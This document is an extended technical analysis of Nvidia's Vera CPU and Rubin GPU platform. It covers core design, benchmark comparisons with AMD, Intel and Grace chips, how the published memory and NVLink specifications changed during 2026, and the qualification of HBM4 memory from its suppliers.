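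Decoding ten instructions at once helps only if the core fetches the right ten. Programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet, so the core predicts which instruction comes next and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Olympus can predict two jumps to other parts of the program in a single cycle. This should help with compilers and similar tools, which agents use often and which have many branches.

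The core also has to wait if its data arrive late. Reading from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, or several hundred cycles, so processors keep recent data in small, fast memories called caches. Each Olympus core has a 96-kilobyte data cache and a 2-megabyte second-level cache, and all 88 cores share a 164-megabyte third-level cache. Circuits called prefetchers predict which data the program will need next and load them into a cache early.

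Olympus has five kinds of prefetcher. The stream prefetcher follows data that a program reads in sequence, and the spatial prefetcher looks for patterns among nearby addresses. The indirect prefetcher fetches data whose addresses the program first has to look up. The correlated-miss prefetcher records a chain of addresses that missed the cache and replays it if the chain starts again.

Nvidia emphasizes the fifth, the graph prefetcher, the most. For example, a program might go through a list of customer numbers and open each customer's record. It can't locate a record until it has read the number. Once the prefetcher has learned this pattern, it reads ahead in the list and fetches the records before the program requests them. Cozma and Lam point out that Intel has sold chips with a similar mechanism since at least 2022, though Nvidia's version may handle more complicated chains of lookups.

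The core has six vector units for arithmetic on long lists of numbers, each of which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Each 128-bit unit holds two 64-bit numbers, so the core can process 12 numbers per cycle. Grace has four such units and can process eight. AMD's core has four 512-bit units, according to xpu.pub, but two of them can only add. It can therefore multiply 16 numbers per cycle and add 16 others. Vera's lower vector throughput matters less because Nvidia's customers can run heavy arithmetic on a GPU.

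### Spatial Multithreading

Many server cores can run two threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. A single thread often leaves much of a core idle, for instance while it waits for memory, and a second thread can use the idle parts. Vera's 88 cores can run 176 threads this way.

In ordinary multithreading, such as Intel's Hyper-Threading, the threads split some of the core's buffers and share the units that do the calculations, with either thread using whichever units are free in a given cycle. Olympus instead physically divides nearly all of the core into two halves, and the threads share mainly the caches. Nvidia calls this Spatial Multithreading. If the second thread is idle, the core automatically gives all its resources to the first.

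Nvidia's white paper contrasts this with an ordinary core, which its diagram shows switching between two threads at every stage. Cozma and Lam call the diagram a technical error. Ordinary cores do often alternate between threads when fetching and decoding instructions, but their calculating units can work on both threads in the same cycle. Nvidia's method is still a form of simultaneous multithreading, but it divides the core more strictly between the threads.

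The division gives each thread half the width of the core when both are active. Each can then decode about five instructions per cycle and normally has three vector units, although a setting lets the threads share those units unless both need them. When one thread is waiting for memory, the other presumably can't use its half of the core, though it could on an Intel chip. In return, the threads don't compete for calculating units, so the speed of each is easier to predict. That is useful to a cloud company that rents the two halves of a core to different customers.

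The gain from running a second thread per core depends heavily on the program. Moore and colleagues found that it made most of the scientific applications faster, by 11 percent on average. On the Intel chip the gain was 5 percent, counting only the applications that gained. The largest gain was for Neutral, a small program that simulates neutrons, which ran 1.91 times as fast. Its threads spend most of their time waiting for memory, so half a core is enough for each.

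The worst case was FT, a test based on Fourier transforms, which fell to 0.61 times its former speed on a large problem. The two threads pushed each other's data out of the shared caches, and 5.5 times as many reads missed the last-level cache. When the researchers made the program work on smaller blocks of data, the loss became a gain of 13 percent. Nvidia promises that its method reduces the "noisy neighbor" effect, in which one thread slows another, but the effect can still be severe when both threads need a lot of cache, as they did in FT.

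### Memory bandwidth and latency

Vera's memory has 32 channels, each of which moves 4 bytes per transfer and makes 9,600 million transfers a second. Its highest possible bandwidth is therefore:

9,600 million transfers per second × 4 bytes × 32 channels = 1,228.8 GB/s

Moore and colleagues ran STREAM, a standard test of how much of this bandwidth a program can use. It multiplies every number in one long list by a constant, adds the matching number from a second list and stores the sum in a third. Each list was at least four times the size of the largest cache, so most of the data had to come from memory. Vera reached 1,088.2 GB/s, or 88.6 percent of its maximum. Some loss is normal, because memory chips must pause to refresh their contents and to switch between reading and writing. Grace reached 82.3 percent of its own, much lower maximum.

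This agrees with Nvidia's white paper, which puts the usable share at close to 90 percent. It also shows that by the time of the test, Nvidia had hardware whose memory ran at its full rated speed. Vera needs few cores to use most of its bandwidth, as twelve cores alone reached 725.5 GB/s, two-thirds of the total.

Vera's more than threefold lead over the AMD chip probably overstates its advantage, because xpu.pub lists Vera's maximum bandwidth as only twice that of AMD's best current chips. The rest of the gap may come from Amazon's version of the AMD chip or from how the test runs on it. Moore and colleagues could not calculate a maximum for the rented machines because they did not know which memory modules Amazon had installed.

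Bandwidth is a poor guide to latency, the time that a single read takes. The researchers measured latency with a chain of reads in which each one supplies the address of the next, so that the processor can't start several at once. Vera was the fastest of the four as long as the data fitted into 128 megabytes. This does not prove that its caches are faster, because the test repeats the same random chain, which a correlated-miss prefetcher can learn, and the researchers could not switch the prefetchers off. Only programs that repeat their irregular reads would benefit in the same way.

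With more than 512 megabytes of data, most reads had to go to main memory, and Vera was the slowest of the four. Nvidia advertises up to 40 percent lower latency than a rival's in its white paper. Both results can be right, because Nvidia measured latency while many cores were using the memory heavily, and the Bristol test made one read at a time. A chip with more bandwidth can handle more traffic before reads have to queue, so Vera's advantage appears only under load.

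The researchers also timed how long a change made by one core takes to reach another. On Vera the slowest pair took 77 nanoseconds, and the average was 17 percent lower than on Grace and 31 percent lower than on the Intel chip. AMD builds its processor from dies of eight cores each. Two cores on the same die took only about 27 nanoseconds, the best result of all, but cores on different dies took 130 to 244. Vera has all its cores on one die, so programmers have less reason to worry about which core runs which thread. ServeTheHome points out that Nvidia moved the memory controllers to separate chips.

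### The scientific codes

Across the six applications, Vera was on average 1.89 times as fast as Grace. (The average is a geometric mean, the usual choice for ratios.) The Intel chip reached 1.72. The results for five of the applications, with one or two threads per core, whichever was faster, were:

| Application | What it simulates | Vera's speed relative to Grace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Flow of air and liquids | 2.20 |
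| WRF | Weather | 2.07 |
| NAMD | Large molecules | 1.88 |
| CP2K | Atoms in a mineral | 1.68 |
| CASTEP | Properties of materials | 1.43 |

Vera has 22 percent more cores than Grace and 2.42 times its measured bandwidth. OpenFOAM, which depends mostly on bandwidth, sped up by almost as much as the bandwidth increased. Smaller test programs showed the same pattern. CloverLeaf, a fluid simulation that also depends on bandwidth, ran 2.76 times as fast as on Grace. The average speedup was 2.41 times for four such programs and 2.13 times for the NAS benchmarks, a set of nine short calculations from fluid dynamics and related fields.

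Vera did worst in programs that depend on arithmetic. In miniBUDE, which tests how a drug molecule might fit a protein, the AMD chip was 2.38 times as fast as Vera. Each of the AMD chip's vector instructions can process four times as many numbers, so each Vera core had to carry out 3.9 times as many instructions. Vera completed 1.8 times as many per cycle, which made up for less than half of the difference. The Intel chip ran GROMACS, which also simulates molecules, 1.65 times as fast as Vera, and it was also faster in CASTEP.

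AMD also won one NAS benchmark, CG, by 22 percent, but only on the large version of the problem. Vera was faster on a smaller version. On the large one, it often had to stop to work out where in memory its data were, because its table of recent addresses was too small. Vera beat both rivals on EP, a NAS benchmark meant to measure arithmetic, but that result should count for little because the rivals' cores were busy only 53 to 61 percent of the time, for reasons the researchers could not find.

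### How much the limits of the study matter

Nvidia lent the researchers the sample before release and let them visit its headquarters. The researchers chose the applications by how often British scientists use them, which is better than using a list from the manufacturer. Nvidia chose the chip, and may have picked one that runs somewhat faster than average, but it would have the same number of memory channels and the same vector units.

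The sample ran on an air-cooled test board with its power capped at the equivalent of 450 watts. Nvidia offers settings from 250 to 450 watts, so the cap probably did not make Vera look slower than the finished product. Vera should run slower at lower settings, which an operator might choose to leave more power for the GPUs. The study includes no energy measurements.

The researchers tested a single CPU without a GPU. The missing GPU is a serious gap, because Vera's main job in an NVL72 rack is to supply data to GPUs. Testing only one CPU matters little, since each Vera in the rack works mainly with its own two GPUs.

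These limits do little to weaken the comparison with Grace. Grace was running in a working supercomputer, and a gap of nearly two to one is far too wide to come from an unusually fast sample chip, even though the researchers ran each application only once per setting. The measured bandwidth also remains valid, provided that the reported cut in the racks' CPU memory leaves all 32 channels in use. The finding that Vera is weak in arithmetic holds as well, because that weakness comes from its narrow vector units.

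The ranking against AMD and Intel is much less certain. The AMD and Intel chips tested were 96-core versions made for Amazon's cloud, and both companies sell larger chips. Amazon's AMD machine also did not offer a second thread per core. In miniBUDE, the compiler used only half the width of the Intel chip's vector units, so that result understates the chip's performance.

The software may also have slowed Vera, because the researchers used general mathematical libraries that nobody had yet tuned for Olympus. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*, reports Nvidia's estimate of the gain from tuning. But AMD and Intel also have tuned libraries, which the researchers left out to keep the comparison fair, so using tuned libraries on every processor could raise or lower Vera's ranking.

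An October test by the website Phoronix helps fill these gaps. According to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, a German summary, Phoronix compared a server with two Vera CPUs with standard AMD and Intel models, including the 128-core EPYC 9755. Vera again did well in scientific programs that need high memory bandwidth, and in several measurements it did more work per watt than its rivals. In OpenFOAM, though, it beat the AMD chips only in some cases. The results support Bristol's general finding and suggest that Vera has a smaller lead over AMD's standard chips.

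### Tests closer to agent work

The Bristol results are only indirect evidence about agents, because simulating weather is not much like running an agent's code. Tests of compilers, databases and Python are more like that work. Larabel, who writes for Phoronix, published the first such tests on 26 May 2026, three months after Nvidia shipped the first samples of the platform. Cozma and Lam report that Vera's average was 10 percent higher than that of the EPYC 9575F, a fast-clocked AMD chip, and 63 percent higher than Grace's.

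Nvidia had more control over this test than over Bristol's. Larabel worked at Nvidia's headquarters for one day, chose from workloads the company permitted, and was not allowed to monitor power or clock speed. The results show that Vera is fast at work Nvidia considers suitable, but not how often a buyer's programs will do that kind of work.

In July, Nvidia published its own results for SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of benchmark programs. The results cover only integer work, such as compiling, and omit floating-point arithmetic, where Bristol later found Vera's weaknesses. A server with two Vera CPUs scored 925, 3 percent more than the 898 scored by one with two AMD EPYC 9755s. Nvidia's charts instead compare speed per core and show Vera up to 1.8 times as fast in four selected programs. Across all the integer programs, Vera was 1.5 times as fast per core, with 176 cores to AMD's 256.

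The fairer comparison depends on the buyer. Speed per core matters to someone waiting for an agent to finish, and total performance matters to an operator who wants as much work as possible from each server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* quotes Ian Buck as saying that Nvidia's design "will come at the cost of the legacy workload". The AMD chip was also easier to beat per core because its clock speed, as ServeTheHome notes, is fairly low.

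Even Vera's 3 percent lead is doubtful. ServeTheHome found that Nvidia's score for the AMD server differed from the official score by about 16 percent. The official score is presumably higher, in which case AMD leads by more than 10 percent. Nvidia reasonably used the same free compiler for both machines, but manufacturers usually submit official scores obtained with the compiler that best suits their chip.

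Roach's test in October found that Vera led in Python, which many agents use to run their tools. But Roach noted that nobody has a standard test that follows an agent's work from start to finish. The published results support Nvidia's claim that Vera quickly runs the kind of code agents use. How much sooner an agent finishes depends on how long it spends waiting for the CPU.

None of these tests includes Venice, AMD's next generation of server chips. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* lists Venice with up to 256 cores and 16 memory channels at 12,800 million transfers a second. At 8 bytes per transfer, that is 1,638 GB/s, a third more than Vera, although ServeTheHome expected a smaller gap. Venice could end Vera's lead in bandwidth among CPUs that companies buy separately. An NVL72 rack comes with Vera, so the gain over Grace matters more to its buyers.

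## How the specifications changed between announcement and shipment

The Bristol test confirmed the memory bandwidth that Nvidia publishes for the Vera CPU. Nvidia raised its figure for the Rubin GPU from 13 terabytes a second in March 2025 to 22 in January 2026, then lowered it to 19.2 in September 2026. It cut the speed of NVLink at the same time, and analysts reported changes to the GPU's power rating and the CPU's memory.

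### What changed, and when

Nvidia gave the first figure for Rubin's HBM4 bandwidth at GTC in March 2025. Wccftech listed it as 13 TB/s for a whole rack, but it must be for one GPU, since the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack already reach a combined 576 TB/s. By September 2025 the target had risen to 20.5 TB/s, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. At CES in January 2026 Nvidia announced 22 TB/s, along with an NVLink speed of 3.6 TB/s per GPU. Nvidia warned in its press release that specifications were "subject to change without notice".

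The best evidence for the date of the cut is a reference note in Hadidi's paper. The note dates Nvidia's revision of its product page to between 1 and 11 September 2026 and cites an archived copy from 17 July with the old figures. Spheron, a cloud company, copied the same table on 16 August, when it still listed 22 and 3.6. Nvidia's current page lists 19.2 and 3.

Nvidia did not correct all its documents at once, so for more than two weeks a buyer could find two official bandwidths for the same chip. The June datasheet still gave the old figures when Hadidi looked at it on 28 September, and Nvidia had replaced it by 9 October.

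News sites did not report the bandwidth cut until late October, about seven weeks after Nvidia made it. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reported the change on 26 October and attributed it to documents from that month. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported an official comment from Nvidia on 29 October. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) said that Nvidia had "quietly edited" the specification sheet.

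In the table, the HBM4, NVLink and power figures are for one GPU, and the CPU memory is for a whole NVL72 rack.

| Date | Published by Nvidia | Reported by analysts or the press |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | HBM4 13 TB/s | None |
| September 2025 | None | HBM4 20.5 TB/s |
| January 2026 | HBM4 22 TB/s, NVLink 3.6 TB/s | None |
| February 2026 | None | HBM4 about 20 TB/s in first shipments, power 1.8 or 2.3 kW |
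| June 2026 | HBM4 22 TB/s, NVLink 3.6 TB/s, CPU memory 54 TB | CPU memory halved |
| July 2026 | HBM4 22 TB/s, NVLink 3.6 TB/s | CPU memory about 28 TB |
| September 2026 | HBM4 19.2 TB/s, NVLink 3 TB/s | None |
| November 2026 | CPU memory "up to" 54 TB | None |

### How fast the memory has to run

Each HBM4 stack has a connection 2,048 bits wide, and each data pin carries one bit per transfer. Eight stacks therefore move 16,384 bits, or 2,048 bytes, at a time:

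transfers per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 2,048 bytes

A memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s requires each pin to carry about 10.7 gigabits a second. The original 13 TB/s required only 6.3, and the current 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4.

Nvidia had little choice but to raise the bandwidth through faster pins, because the package has room for only eight memory stacks and adding more would have meant redesigning it. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that Nvidia asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4. They published it on 25 February, the day Kress announced the samples, and already expected the first shipments to come in closer to 20 TB/s because the memory makers were struggling to reach Nvidia's target. Their estimate was close, if anything slightly too high.

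Even 19.2 TB/s is almost 50% more than Nvidia promised in March 2025, so whether Nvidia fell short depends on which announcement a buyer planned around.

### What the cut does to replies

Where memory bandwidth limits decode, the cut lengthens each step by the ratio of the old speed to the new:

22 ÷ 19.2 = 1.146

The minimum time for a step rises by about 15 percent, which reduces the maximum tokens per second by about 13 percent. In the earlier example of 64 users sharing one tray, the minimum step time rises from 9.5 to 10.9 milliseconds, and each user's maximum speed drops from about 105 tokens per second to 91.

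Real replies should lose slightly less speed, because part of each step goes to communication and other work that does not depend on memory bandwidth. In Hadidi's simulations, doubling the bandwidth reduced the time per token by 39 to 49 percent, which implies that memory reads took up 78 to 98 percent of that time. If the same holds for a Rubin rack, the bandwidth cut lengthens each step by 11 to 14 percent. Prefill of long prompts does not slow down, because arithmetic speed limits it and Nvidia left the peak arithmetic speeds unchanged.

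Nvidia made a deeper cut to the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server board with eight GPUs for buyers who don't want a whole rack. According to HardverFokusz.hu, its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB and its bandwidth fell 26 percent, from 176 to 130 TB/s. These numbers would fit GPUs that use seven memory stacks instead of eight. Seven stacks of 36 GB on each of eight GPUs make 2,016 GB, and at the NVL72's pin speed they would deliver 134 TB/s. Nvidia may be using packages with one bad stack, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. Buyers can't assume that the GPUs in an NVL8 have as much memory as those listed for an NVL72 rack.

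### NVLink and the network between racks

Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, which lowers the total for a rack from 260 to 216 TB/s. A transfer limited only by link speed takes 20 percent longer. The slowdown matters most for mixture-of-experts models spread over all 72 GPUs.

Chu and colleagues describe GPUs with 36 links, each carrying 400 gigabits a second in each direction. The rack has 36 switch chips, so each GPU has one link to every switch chip. Nvidia could reach the new figure by using only 30 links or by slowing all 36 to about 333 gigabits. Slower links are more likely, because dropping six links per GPU would leave six switch chips in every rack unused, and Nvidia's page still lists the same 1,296 chips.

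One published speed, the bandwidth for traffic between racks, rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s per rack, most likely because Nvidia started to count the rack's 18 BlueField-4 chips, which it used to leave out. At 0.1 TB/s in each direction, those chips can carry 3.6 TB/s, which is exactly the increase. HardverFokusz.hu reported the change as an improvement, but it probably isn't one.

### The rivalry with AMD

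AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI GPUs, had announced the MI455X with 432 GB of memory and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth. At 13 TB/s, Rubin would have had a third less bandwidth. The later targets of 20.5 and 22 TB/s would both have put it ahead.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes the last increase to this competition. Chu and colleagues likewise say that Nvidia asked for faster memory to catch up with AMD's MI450 series. Both accounts of Nvidia's motive come from outsiders, but they are plausible because the first increase took Rubin just past AMD's figure and faster pins take memory makers a great deal of effort.

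AMD's memory doesn't have to run as fast to reach its bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s. If its stacks hold 36 GB each, like Nvidia's, its 432 GB takes twelve stacks, and each pin needs to carry only about 6.4 gigabits a second. Nvidia uses eight stacks, so its pins would have to run 50% faster to match that bandwidth.

Rubin's published bandwidth was 12 percent above the MI455X's in January, but has been 2 percent below it since September. The 2 percent gap is too small to influence a purchase, especially as both figures are peaks that no program reaches. The difference in memory capacity matters more. Hashrate Index lists 31 TB of HBM4 for AMD's Helios rack, 50 percent more than the 20.7 TB in an NVL72. An operator can use the extra memory to keep more users' KV caches in HBM or to run a large model on fewer GPUs. For example, Kimi K2 in FP8 would fit on three of AMD's GPUs but needs four of Nvidia's.

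### GPU power

Reports early in 2026 said that Nvidia had raised the Rubin GPU's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Rumors from the supply chain also described two versions of the chip, one for each rating. According to Chu and colleagues, there is only one version, with two default settings in software. Max-Q limits the GPU to 1,800 watts and gives what Nvidia considers the best performance per watt. Max-P allows 2,300 watts for the highest speed, but it increases the rack's power draw by 20 percent and its speed by much less. Operators can also choose any other limit up to 2,300 watts.

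Nvidia may have added the higher power setting late in development, which would make the reported rise partly true. But buyers who had planned for 1.8 kilowatts could still run the GPU at that level. The higher setting adds 36 kilowatts to the GPU power of each rack, and the building has to supply that power and remove the heat.

Nvidia's current product page doesn't list the GPU's wattage. In its June datasheet, Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts per GPU when it projected the performance of the NVL4, a system with four of them. On the product page, Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and everything that supports it. If the GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 would remain for its share of the CPU, switches, network and cooling, but half a Vera CPU alone can draw 225. Nvidia's planning therefore assumes that GPUs run well below their maximum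 most of the time.

### CPU memory

The evidence for the cut in CPU memory comes from analysts at the market research firm TrendForce, which announced on 10 June that Nvidia had decided to halve the memory on each superchip. *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (TrendForce, 2026) attributes the decision to limited supply. Under the memory makers' early plans for 2027, Nvidia would get only about 60 percent of the low-power memory it needed, so it chose to build more CPUs with less memory each. TrendForce (2026) repeated the finding in August.

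The June release gives no figure in terabytes. The 28 TB comes from GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, by way of Wccftech and TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). GF Securities expects Nvidia to use memory modules of 96 GB instead of 192. Each Vera CPU has eight modules, and a rack has 36 CPUs:

8 × 192 GB × 36 = 55.3 TB

8 × 96 GB × 36 = 27.6 TB

Nvidia's own 54 TB is the same as the first result, except that Nvidia rounds each CPU's memory to 1.5 TB before multiplying.

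GF Securities puts more weight on cost. It estimates that the smaller modules lower the price of a rack's CPU memory from about $1.2 million to $586,000. These estimates deserve some caution because they conflict with another figure in the same article, which says that with the larger modules, memory would make up 29 percent of a $2.1 million bill for parts. That is about $600,000, half the estimated price of the CPU memory alone.

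Nvidia's published figures do not show whether the cut took place. The June datasheet, which Nvidia finished twelve days after TrendForce's release, lists 54 TB, and the current page lists "Up to 54 TB". A footnote in the datasheet already described all values as maximums, although HardverFokusz.hu treated the new wording as a change. A rack with 28 TB would therefore be consistent with either document. Chu and colleagues had reported in February that Nvidia offered both 128 GB and 192 GB modules, so racks could differ even before the reported cut. A buyer would need to check the order for the amount.

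Smaller modules would reduce the CPU's memory capacity but probably not slow it down, as long as all eight sockets stay filled. At full capacity, one CPU's memory could hold about 1,400 KV caches of the size in the Kimi K2 example, and at half capacity about 700. In practice it would hold fewer, because the operating system and the agents' sandboxes also need space.

### A wrong figure for FP8

Some changes in Rubin's reported specifications came from mistakes by third parties. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026), who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, had to correct the chip's FP8 speed by a factor of 4.4. The paper argues that much of scientific computing, which traditionally uses 64-bit numbers, could run on the 8-bit tensor cores of AI chips. The method represents each long number by several short ones, multiplies those, and reconstructs the long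 result. Replacing one 64-bit operation takes many FP8 operations, so the chip's FP8 speed limits how fast the method can run.

Until early July 2026, the paper listed Rubin's FP8 speed as about 4 petaflops. Matsuoka traced this number to early unofficial tables, which had apparently listed the 16-bit speed as the FP8 speed. Nvidia's specification of 30 June for an eight-GPU system gives 140 petaflops, or 17.5 per GPU. With the correct speed, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of about 473 teraflops for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, compared with 108 teraflops with the wrong speed.

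Nvidia had barely changed the FP8 figure. At GTC in March 2025 it announced 1.2 exaflops per rack, according to Wccftech. Dividing that by the rack's 72 GPUs gives about 17 petaflops each, which would have exposed the mistake. Another sign was that Nvidia advertises 200 teraflops for 64-bit multiplication by this kind of emulation, almost twice the maximum that the wrong speed implies.

The corrected version of the paper, dated 3 September 2026, still assumes a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, a figure Nvidia replaced at about the same time. The paper mainly covers programs that depend on memory bandwidth, and its projected limits for them on Rubin are therefore about 15 percent too high.

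### Whether the samples had frozen the specifications

Nvidia lowered the published speeds of the GPU's memory and NVLink six months after Tom's Hardware took the first samples as a sign that the specifications were final.

The claim could still be true if Nvidia had settled on slower memory before February and left the old number in its documents. Chu and colleagues expected about 20 TB/s in the same week, so some people in the industry evidently had doubts by then. But Nvidia issued a new datasheet with 22 TB/s in June, four months after the samples. Although it marked the values as preliminary, it had little reason to repeat a number it already knew was wrong. More likely, Nvidia was still hoping for faster memory in June and gave up over the summer.

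The reduction in CPU memory is stronger evidence against the claim, if TrendForce is right. In its June release, TrendForce described the reduction as recent and tied it to memory makers' plans for 2027. That would mean Nvidia changed the rack's memory capacity after customers had samples, regardless of what it had decided about bandwidth.

The samples were a better guide to the specifications that Nvidia could not change quickly. The peak arithmetic speeds, the 288 GB of HBM4 per GPU and the number of chips in an NVL72 are the same today as in the June datasheet. Changing any of them would have required new silicon or a new package. Nvidia can run the HBM4 more slowly without either, and can change the CPU's memory by fitting different modules. In February, a buyer could reasonably have relied on 17.5 petaflops in FP8, but should have allowed for memory bandwidth below 22 TB/s.

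The labels on Nvidia's documents were a more reliable sign than the samples of whether the specifications were final. The June datasheet labels its specifications "Preliminary information", but the table on the current product page has no such note. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) relays ServeTheHome's report that the lower figures are final. By then, the first production hardware was arriving.

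## Qualifying the memory and parts, and judging reports of delay

Nvidia buys HBM4 memory from SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. It can't sell a Rubin GPU until the GPU's memory has passed Nvidia's tests, so volume sales depend on the suppliers making enough stacks that pass. Several reports in 2026 claimed that memory testing or production, or the testing of some other part, was running late.

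### How a memory stack passes or fails

A memory maker first tests each stack on its own equipment. Even when hot, the stack must store data without errors while every data pin runs at the required speed. Heat makes the tiny charges in memory cells leak away faster, so the memory must refresh its cells more often, and it cannot read cells while refreshing them. In a Rubin package, the stacks sit beside two compute dies and the GPU draws about two kilowatts, so a stack that reaches full speed alone on a test bench may not reach it in the package.

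The maker then sends stacks to its customer, which tries them in a test vehicle, a package built only for testing. In a footnote to its March announcement, Micron (2026) bases its pin speed figure of over 11 gigabits a second on its own tests and on "confidential customer test vehicle validation". That is better evidence than a laboratory result alone, but a test vehicle may differ from the final GPU, and Micron does not disclose what share of its stacks reach that speed.

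The share of stacks that reach the required speed matters because Nvidia needs hundreds of stacks for every rack. Its old bandwidth figure for the GPU required 10.7 gigabits per second per pin, and the current one requires 9.4. Nvidia lowered the figure even though both companies claimed speeds above the old requirement, with Samsung (2026) advertising 11.7. Probably too few stacks reached 10.7 in a finished package, or one supplier's stacks fell short. If Nvidia mixes memory from three companies, it can promise only the speed that the slowest memory reaches. A lower requirement also lets more stacks pass, so Nvidia could accept slower memory to get more of it.

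Failures after assembly are expensive. If 99 percent of stacks survive assembly, the chance that all eight in a package work is 0.99⁸, or 92 percent. At 98 percent, the chance drops to 85 percent, and Nvidia has to scrap or downgrade about one package in seven, including compute dies that may still work. Buyers therefore test stacks for reliability as well as speed.

### Testing trays, racks and clusters

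A compute tray fails if coolant leaks, if a chip overheats at full load, or if a connection makes too many errors. A factory can find leaks by filling the cooling loop with pressurized gas and checking whether the pressure drops. It then runs the chips hard for hours, because weak parts tend to fail early. Some faults appear only in a complete rack. For example, a poor contact in an NVLink cable may corrupt data only when the GPUs exchange it at full speed.

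Cloud companies run their own models on the racks and compare the results with those from older hardware. They load the network until it becomes congested. They also cause failures on purpose, such as by cutting power to a tray during a training run, to see whether the software detects the failure, moves the work elsewhere and resumes from the last saved state. A rack in which every part works can still fail this test. The fix is often new software or firmware, which engineers can usually deliver much faster than new silicon.

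A few sample racks are unlikely to reveal rare faults. Suppose one tray in a thousand has a bad seal. A customer with one sample rack, which holds 18 trays, has about a 1.8 percent chance of getting a bad one. A factory that ships 1,000 racks a month would ship about 18 bad trays every month. Some faults will therefore be found only after production shipments start, however careful the qualification was.

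Racks can delay a product even when its chips are ready. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* relayed a forecast from the investment bank Evercore that Vera Rubin might arrive early because its silicon was already in mass production. The article noted that Nvidia still had to finish designing the rack and qualify it with customers.

### What finished trays change

If the February rumor about finished compute trays is right, much of the testing has moved from the server makers to Nvidia and its contractors. They would qualify one tray design, and each server maker would only check the trays it receives.

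A cloud company also has less testing to do. When every server maker uses the same tray, the company can learn a good deal about a Quanta rack by testing one from Foxconn. This probably helped production rise quickly. But a server maker can't get around a shortage by fitting its own board or cold plate, and a credible report of a tray fault at any one server maker would matter for the whole platform.

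Nvidia's public statements are consistent with the rumor but don't confirm it. In its 31 May announcement, Nvidia said it had 150 supply partners in Taiwan alone (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia has no chip or server factories of its own, so any trays it supplied would also come from such partners.

### When the memory makers began volume sales

| Company | Date of statement | What it said about HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
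| SK hynix | October 2025 | Shipments to begin in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Samsung | 12 February 2026 | Mass production begun, commercial units shipped |
| Micron | 16 March 2026 | Volume shipments begun in the first quarter |
| SK hynix | 23 April 2026 | In full-scale mass production |
| Samsung | First-quarter results, 2026 | Volume sales for Vera Rubin begun |
| SK hynix | July 2026 | Mass shipments begun in the second quarter |

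SK hynix finished developing its HBM4 in September 2025, TrendForce reported. The next month it announced that shipments would start before the end of the year (StorageNewsletter, *SK hynix*, 2025). In April 2026 it told investors that it was concentrating on increasing supply to Nvidia (Asia Business Daily, *SK hynix*). But in its July release, which the German website Hartware reprinted, it dated the start of mass shipments to the second quarter of 2026. The shipments planned for late 2025 were presumably samples or small early lots, so reading the October statement as a forecast of volume sales would put them about two quarters too early.

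Samsung's February announcement named no customer. A day later, The Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins 'world's first' battle in HBM4 race* (2026) reported that the memory was understood to have already passed Nvidia's quality tests. But the same day, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) placed all three suppliers in the final stages of validation, with Samsung ahead and Micron slowest. TrendForce expected Samsung to finish validation in the second quarter and only then start mass production.

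These accounts may differ because companies use "mass production" loosely. Samsung could also have started production before the last tests were over, as Nvidia did with its own chips. In none of these statements did a memory maker say outright that Nvidia had qualified its product. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, recounts that Samsung said with its first-quarter results that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 specifically for Vera Rubin. This is the clearest evidence of qualification, because Nvidia has little reason to buy large quantities of memory that it can't use.

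Nobody has published reliable figures for each supplier's share of Rubin's memory. TrendForce expected Nvidia to use all three suppliers, because none could meet the demand alone, and thought SK hynix would probably keep an advantage. Borecraft's investment blog post *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* puts SK hynix's share at close to two-thirds. It also cites the research firm Counterpoint's shares of revenue from all kinds of HBM in the third quarter of 2025: 57 percent for SK hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron. Those shares predate volume production of HBM4, so they are weak evidence of how Rubin's memory is divided.

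Samsung's share may have grown since. S&P Global (2026) reported a projection that Samsung's HBM4 sales would triple from the second quarter to the third. SK hynix remains a major supplier, and in July NVIDIA (2026) named SK hynix's HBM4 as the memory for a planned two-gigawatt AI cloud in Korea.

### Reports about the 2026 platform

The first notable claim of a delay came in 2025 from Fubon Research, part of a large Taiwanese bank. According to Wccftech, Fubon said that Nvidia was redesigning Rubin to compete with AMD's MI450, and that the redesign would delay Rubin by four to six months and leave only limited volume in 2026. TrendForce reported that Nvidia denied the claim and said Rubin remained on track.

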